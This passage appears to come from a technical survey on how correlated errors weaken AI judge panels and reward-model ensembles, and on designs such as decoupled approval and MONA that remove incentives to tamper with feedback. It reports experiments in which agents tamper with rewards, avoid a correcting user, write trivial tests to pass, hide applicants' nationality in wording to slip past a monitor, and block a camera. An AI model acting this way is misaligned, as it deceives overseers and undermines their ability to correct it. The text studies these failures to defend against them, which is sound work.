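In the example where half of all errors are shared, ρ is about 0.47, so the five sources are worth 1.7 independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with that correlation is worth more than 2.1 independent sources. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar ceiling on accuracy. Under its formula, if each member of an ensemble is right 84 percent of the time and ρ is 0.4, the ensemble's accuracy cannot exceed 94 percent, however many members it has.

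Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. With a ρ of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind could not have raised this number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

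Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the annotators. But on two further data sets of this type, the panel was equivalent to only 2.4 and 2.5 judges, while the figures for human annotators across all three data sets ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. Unanimity was still the best sign of a correct answer, so the reversal in the five-source example did not occur. The panel was right on 91 percent of the items where all nine agreed and about 63 percent of the rest, but independent judges would have been right on 99.99 percent of the unanimous items.

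Using more accurate judges does not eliminate shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on pairs of answers. Each chose the better answer 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3 percent of the time, whereas a vote among independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

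It is unclear why the strongest models err together. Question difficulty is one possible cause, as with the students' programs, but the correlation hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it. A common fine-tuning method also did not reproduce the effect in smaller models. Models from the same company do not reliably share more errors than models from different companies. Three Gemini models were about as correlated with each other as leading models from different companies were. However, *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Those 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, although the panel still outperformed every individual member.

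### Averaging reward models

Shared errors are more dangerous when a system optimises against its judges, because the optimisation searches for answers that the judges overrate. Averaging the scores from several reward models is a natural defence, since an answer that exploits a weakness in one model should get a lower score from the others.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the reward models have to be. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Once another model had learned to produce answers with a high reward, the reward models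 began to disagree, especially those fine-tuned from different language models.

Ensembles of five worked better than single reward models, and ensembles from five separate initial runs worked better than those that shared one. But some faults persisted in every ensemble. Models rewarded for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those rewarded for general summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and an assistant trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. The reward models had all learned from the same preference data, so a new seed could not correct for a misleading pattern in that data. Using separately developed models is not always enough. In a later experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, the average score from four different judges kept rising while accuracy fell.

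Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this by splitting each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is the judge's own. If these parts are independent of each other, the average of J judges has an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u) / J

while the expected disagreement among the judges is

(J − 1) / J · Var(u)

With n judges, the error variance is Var(c) + Var(u)/n, so adding judges reduces only the second term. If Var(c) is 0.04 and Var(u) is 0.16, the error variance is 0.20 with one judge, 0.072 with five and 0.05 with sixteen, and it never falls below 0.04. The amount of disagreement among the judges does not depend on c.

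They also prove that the shared error cannot be determined from the judges' scores alone. If the true quality of one answer were higher by some amount, and every judge's error on that answer were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. This is the mirror-image argument again, and separating quality from error again requires outside information or a further assumption.

The shared error matters more as a program chooses among more answers. Afrin and Shihab show that when a program generates K answers and picks the one with the highest average score, that score exceeds the answer's true quality by at most √(2v · log K) on average, leaving aside any constant error that affects all the answers equally. Here v measures the spread of the errors in the average score. In the example, if the errors are normally distributed and there are so many judges that only the shared error remains,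 v is 0.04 and the limit is 0.47 for 16 answers and 0.74 for 1,000.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the average of several reward models is close enough to the true reward, improvements in the average carry over to the true reward. Averaging brings the score closer to the true reward, but it leaves the error that the models share.

### Counting causes instead of sources

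The vote in Theorem 19 still works if the designers group sources that can fail together from a shared cause, give each group one vote, and assume that at most g groups are corrupt. If there are more than 2g groups, the sound groups outnumber the corrupt ones, and the majority is right for the same reason as before.

Suppose the robot has read 100 stories about the shower from three publishers, and 60 of the stories came from the one corrupt publisher. If every story counts equally, the robot concludes by 60 votes to 40 that standing in the shower is good. If each publisher gets one vote instead, the robot concludes by two votes to one that standing in the shower is bad. Three groups are enough when g is 1, regardless of how many stories each publisher supplied. But if the two sound publishers get their stories from the same agency, there are only two groups, and the guarantee no longer holds.

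Sources often depend on more than one thing, so they do not always fall into separate groups. In the next example, the robot has five readings of the shower's reward, and the true reward is 0. A cross marks each fault that could make a reading wrong.

| Source | Water damage | Ann's mistaken belief | Bad publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sensor in the shower | × | | |
| Ann's actions, seen through the shower's camera | × | × | |
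| Ann's evaluation of the shower's log | × | × | |
| A story Ann tells in the kitchen | | × | |
| A book in the hall | | | × |

If water damage makes the top three readings 1, a majority vote gives the wrong answer. But if the robot knows that at most one of these faults is present, it can conclude that the true reward is 0, even though three of its five sources read 1. The water damage alone would explain the readings if the reward were 0. If the reward were 1, Ann's story and the book would both have to be wrong, which would require two separate faults.

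In general, a value is possible if at most g faults could explain every reading that differs from it. The robot is sure to find the true reward if no 2g faults could together affect all the sources. Here any two faults leave at least one source unaffected, so no single fault can mislead the robot.

A new source is valuable if it isn't exposed to the faults that threaten the existing ones. The book therefore adds more protection than another ten stories from Ann would. Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect when they added five smaller, less accurate models to a panel of six leading ones. The two sets of models made different mistakes, so the larger panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, up from 90.0, but the three most accurate models did better on their own, at 93.3 percent. A source with independent errors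 must still be accurate enough to justify including it in the vote.

It is hard to know which sources can fail together. Designers can trace where each source gets its information, as they would with the publishers. They can also compare the sources' errors on a sample of cases with known answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend for AI judges. But Afrin and Shihab show that if the "known" answers come from one stronger judge, random mistakes by that judge look exactly like an error shared by all the others. They suggest using two references that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate model. A small sample will also miss a shared fault that appears once in a million cases, as Butler and Finelli objected, so the limit g, like q, is ultimately an assumption.

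The argument can fail if the list of faults is incomplete. Suppose Ann and the book's author both grew up believing that showers are good for robots. That belief alone could make every reading wrong except the sensor's, four of the five. If the sensor reads 0 and everything else reads 1, the robot cannot tell whether water has damaged the sensor or the belief is false, and more stories from people who share the belief would not help. An engineer could settle the question by holding a spare sensor under a tap in the laboratory.

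## When the agent can influence its own feedback

Water damage and mistaken beliefs affect the robot's sources whether or not the robot gains from them. But if the robot's own actions cause the errors, training it to get high readings will teach it to cause more of them. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proposed an extreme case, the delusion box, in 2011. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper on reward tampering describes a highly capable AI that builds a box around itself and its reward function, which lets it control everything the reward function receives.

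An agent can also influence the people who supply its feedback, or submit feedback itself. *REALab* gives the example of an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. If the assistant makes the user dependent on addictive games, the user becomes easier to predict and to please, and the ratings go up. In a scenario from the 2018 report by Everitt and Hutter, an AI that governs a city uses residents' clicks on a website to learn what they want. It finds that it can submit as many preferences as it likes, and soon endorses everything it does.

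In these cases the agent is a common cause of error, because it can falsify several sources at once even if they share no equipment, beliefs or publisher. Consulting more residents would not protect the city, because the AI can always submit more clicks than they do.

### Why a limit on corrupt states no longer helps

Theorem 19 treats corruption as a fixed property of each state. Designers can keep that assumption by including the effects of the agent's past actions in the state, but the limit q then becomes very large. Suppose a switch in the cellar of the 1,000-room house falsifies every later reading in every room. Each room counts as two states, one with the switch off and one with it on, so 1,000 of the 2,000 states are corrupt. A vote would need more than 2,000 observing states for each reward, but only 2,000 states exist.

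The theorem's other condition, a reading from a safe state, might still hold while the switch is off, but the robot would have to know the switch's position and be able to turn it off again. The theorem does not cover a permanent change, which an agent that explores at random would eventually cause.

### Direct and indirect incentives to corrupt data

Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report considers an agent with a reward predictor, a program that learns from human data how good a course of events is. The agent chooses plans for which it expects a high predicted reward. When it prefers a plan that corrupts the data, the incentive is direct if the reason is that the false data will raise later predictions, and indirect if the agent prefers the plan for another reason and the false data is a side effect.

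For example, suppose the shower's water garbles the robot's data. If the robot walks through the shower because that is the shortest way to the kitchen, its incentive to corrupt the data is indirect. If it goes there because garbled data will make the predictor give a high reward, the incentive is direct. To tell them apart, Everitt and Hutter compare two plans with the same actions and observations but different data. If the agent values the plans differently, it has a direct incentive to influence the data.

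An indirect incentive is mainly dangerous when it reinforces itself. If the garbled data rates the shower highly, the robot will keep going back. Decoupled data can break this loop because the robot also learns about the shower while it is in the kitchen, where the water has no effect. Everitt and Hutter argue that, with rich enough decoupled data, a good predictor could predict a low reward for tampering before the agent has tried it, which would discourage the agent from starting. A plain reward signal offers no such protection, since the reading rises as soon as the agent corrupts it.

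A patient agent may tamper anyway. Suppose honest work yields a predicted reward of 0.8 a day, while tampering yields 0 for 100 days and then 1 a day once the false data has retrained the predictor. Tampering yields more total reward over any period longer than 500 days. If the predictor learned ten times more slowly, that threshold would rise to 5,000 days, but people's genuine corrections would also take ten times as long to have an effect. A more short-sighted agent would be safer but worse at planning.

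Everitt and Hutter say that the data must be sufficiently decoupled, but they leave open how to measure this. Rohin Shah, who summarised their report in the Alignment Newsletter, says that if the agent's current state determines the corruption and the feedback is about another state, cross-checking can help as long as the two states are not too correlated. A robot that gets feedback about the cellar mostly while it is in the cellar is hardly better off than an ordinary reinforcement learner. An agent that chooses its own questions can also create the correlation itself, by flipping the switch before it asks about the cellar.

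### Designs that remove the incentive

Designers can also change what the agent optimises, so that it gains nothing from false data. One such agent judges every plan with its current reward function, ignoring any later changes to that function. It has no direct incentive to corrupt future data, because that data cannot affect how it judges its plans.

Such an agent may still try to stop people from correcting it. If it foresees that an update will change what it pursues, its current reward function gives it a reason to block the update. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. Stepping on the user's tile corrects the mistake, and two other tiles let the agent change its own rewards for rocks and diamonds.

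| Agent | Best behaviour by its own standard |
|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Makes rocks and diamonds both rewarding, then collects both |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes to it | Does not avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's update as evidence about the intended reward | Visits the user first, if it knows the update is trustworthy, then collects diamonds |

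The agent in the bottom row reasons as a CIRL agent does. If it already knows what data a plan will produce, that data will not change its beliefs, so it cannot plan to become more optimistic. Because false data can still mislead it, Everitt and Hutter combine this design with decoupled data. They also describe an agent that learns from its prediction of the data people would have provided if it had followed a harmless default policy. Tampering cannot affect this hypothetical data, but the default policy may never lead to the situations the agent needs to know about.

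These guarantees assume, among other things, that the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect this function and cooperated only with agents that valued honesty, the agent might have a reason to alter it.

### Decoupled approval

Most of the designs above require an agent that simulates the future. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) achieves a similar result with standard learning algorithms by changing which action the feedback is about.

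Their agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good it would be to take a certain action in the current state. The rating already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest expected approval at each step. This is called myopic optimisation. Each step works as follows:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy and carries it out, which leads to state s′.
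2. It independently draws a second action k from the same policy and asks the supervisor about k.
3. The supervisor's true approval is δ(s, k), but the agent receives δ(s, k) + c(s′), where c(s′) is an error that depends on the state that a led to.
4. The agent makes k more or less likely according to the rating it received. It does not use the rating to judge a.

If a person had to approve each action before the agent took it, the action could not interfere with its own rating. Decoupled approval gives similar protection without making the agent wait. Its supervisor judges only situations that the agent reaches, whereas under the 2017 definition of decoupled feedback, a reading is about a randomly chosen state.

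Suppose the robot can bake a cake, with a true approval of 1, or press a button that adds 5 to the next rating, with a true approval of 0. It currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action taken | Action asked about | True approval | Rating received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | Bake | 1 | 1 |
| Bake | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Bake | 1 | 6 |
| Press | Press | 0 | 5 |

An ordinary learner always asks about the action it has just taken, so it sees only the top and bottom rows. It gets 1 for baking and 5 for pressing the button, so it learns to press it. With decoupled approval, all four rows are equally likely. The average rating is 3.5 when the robot asks about baking and 2.5 when it asks about pressing. Pressing the button raises both averages by 2.5, so baking still leads by 1, which is the true difference.

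### Why the error cancels

The general argument uses policy gradients, a family of algorithms that adjust the parameters θ of a policy π directly. After receiving a rating, the decoupled agent makes the update

θ ← θ + α · (δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α is the step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which θ must change to make k more likely. Averaged over all possible choices of a and k in state s, the part after α is

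E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The left-hand term is the update the agent would make if its ratings were correct. The error can be separated into its own product because s′ depends on the action taken, a, and the agent chose k independently of a. The last factor in that product is always zero:

Σ π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

Action probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy cannot make every action more likely. A bonus that applies equally to every question therefore does not shift the policy on average, however large the bonus is. In ordinary learning, k and a are the same action, so the error depends on k. The product then cannot be split, and the policy moves towards whichever action raises the rating.

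A single parameter can describe the robot's choice. When baking and pressing are equally likely, ∇ log π is 0.5 for baking and −0.5 for pressing. The four rows of the table then contribute 0.5, 0, 3 and −2.5, which average 0.25, the same as with correct ratings. The ordinary learner averages 0.5 and −2.5, which gives −1 and moves it towards the button. The errors cancel only on average, and single updates such as 3 and −2.5 can be far from 0.25, so large errors still make learning noisier.

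Uesato and colleagues also prove a version for Q-learning, in which the estimated differences between actions converge to the true differences in approval. This version needs an extra correction because the agent asks more often about the actions it already favours, and so updates their estimates more often. Without the correction, the agent can still end up tampering.

Decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper but does not detect tampering. The robot does not find out that the button corrupts its ratings, and no one receives a warning when it presses the button by accident. The supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering, because the argument works even if the ratings contain no information about it. Unlike under Theorem 19, the agent does not recover the true reward. It learns that baking is better by 1 than pressing the button, but cannot tell from its inflated ratings how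 good either action is.

In return, the method needs no limit on the number of corrupt states. It instead requires the error to add the same amount to the rating of every action the agent might ask about. The short circuit in the shower breaks this rule, because it replaces the reading with a fixed value. If the button fixed the next rating at 5 instead of adding 5, the averages would be 3 for baking and 2.5 for pressing. The robot would still learn to bake, but half as fast, because half its ratings would contain no information. If it pressed the button at every step, it would learn nothing.

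### The experiment in REALab

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated world that stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent could collect small apples worth 1 each, or stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. It could also push or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsified the next reading, while moving the other falsified all later ones.

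The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The approval ratings came from a program that had learned the task with secure rewards and was not designed to penalise tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learning with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
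| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is probably the rate at which an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reduced tampering to the same rate. A penalty based on a learned tampering detector did not reduce tampering.

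Most of the improvement over standard learning came from approval and myopic optimisation rather than decoupling. The approval agents that asked about their own actions did not seek out the blocks, but used them when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed the incentive to use them. The fairest measure of its effect is the fall in the tampering rate from 18 to 6 percent, because those two agents differed only in decoupling. The researchers averaged only two training runs per agent, but the tampering rate varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs for all agents except the standard learner.

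### Where decoupled approval can fail

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about errors is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. Suppose that instead of pressing the button, the robot can persuade the engineer that persuading her is worth 5. Her opinion of baking does not change. If the robot persuades her half the time, the average rating is 2.5 for persuasion and 1 for baking, so the robot learns to persuade her even though it draws its questions independently.

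The effect of learning depends on how often the robot already takes such an action. If it persuades her with probability ε, the average rating for persuasion is 5ε. This is below the rating for baking as long as ε is less than 20 percent, so learning makes persuasion rarer. If ε is above 20 percent, persuasion becomes more common, which raises its average rating further. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method may still work if self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough at every step. But the threshold is lower for more effective actions. If persuasion raised its own rating to 100, the robot would have to choose it less than 1 percent of the time.

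The method also needs accurate approval. The supervisor has to foresee an action's long-term effects, and decoupling makes this harder because the agent may not take the action she is judging, in which case she never sees what it would have led to. The experiment avoided this difficulty by taking its ratings from a program trained on the true rewards. It also used about 100 million steps of experience, far more than people could rate.

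Generalisation is another open question. The proofs for Q-learning treat each state separately, whereas a neural network applies what it learns in one state to others. Uesato and colleagues ask whether an agent trained with well-designed checks that prevented tampering could still have an incentive to tamper afterwards.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method for language models, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. An early step prepares for a later one, as when an agent disables a sensor and then exploits the gap.

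An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Like decoupled approval, MONA uses a far-sighted rating and optimises only one step ahead. But the rating is of the action the agent takes, not of an independently chosen one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control future states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making the action look better to the overseer than it is. The approval agents that tampered in 18 and 26 percent of episodes in REALab had much the same design, and they tampered when a single action was enough to do so.

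Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An overseer checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The ordinary learner wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent had a lower observed reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

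In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary learner got past the monitor by hiding the information in its wording, for instance describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary learner's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

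The remaining setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could get reward for pushing both into the hole, but the fully myopic agent did not.

These results depend on how the overseer forms her approval. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model make the decision and used its result as the approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, the frozen model responded to the tone, and the hack returned. Approval therefore has to depend on whether the overseer thinks a plan looks good in advance, not on how it turned out. This also limits what the agent can achieve, because it will not learn a brilliant plan if no overseer can recognise that the plan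 is brilliant.

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that just returns the answers needed to pass its tests. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people may not understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, since developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

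In practice, overseers will often be programs that have learned to imitate human approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested such overseers. In the original project's published data, an ordinary learner hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of episodes, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never did and completed the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward. The best resulting agent also never hacked the reward, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes.

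That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.
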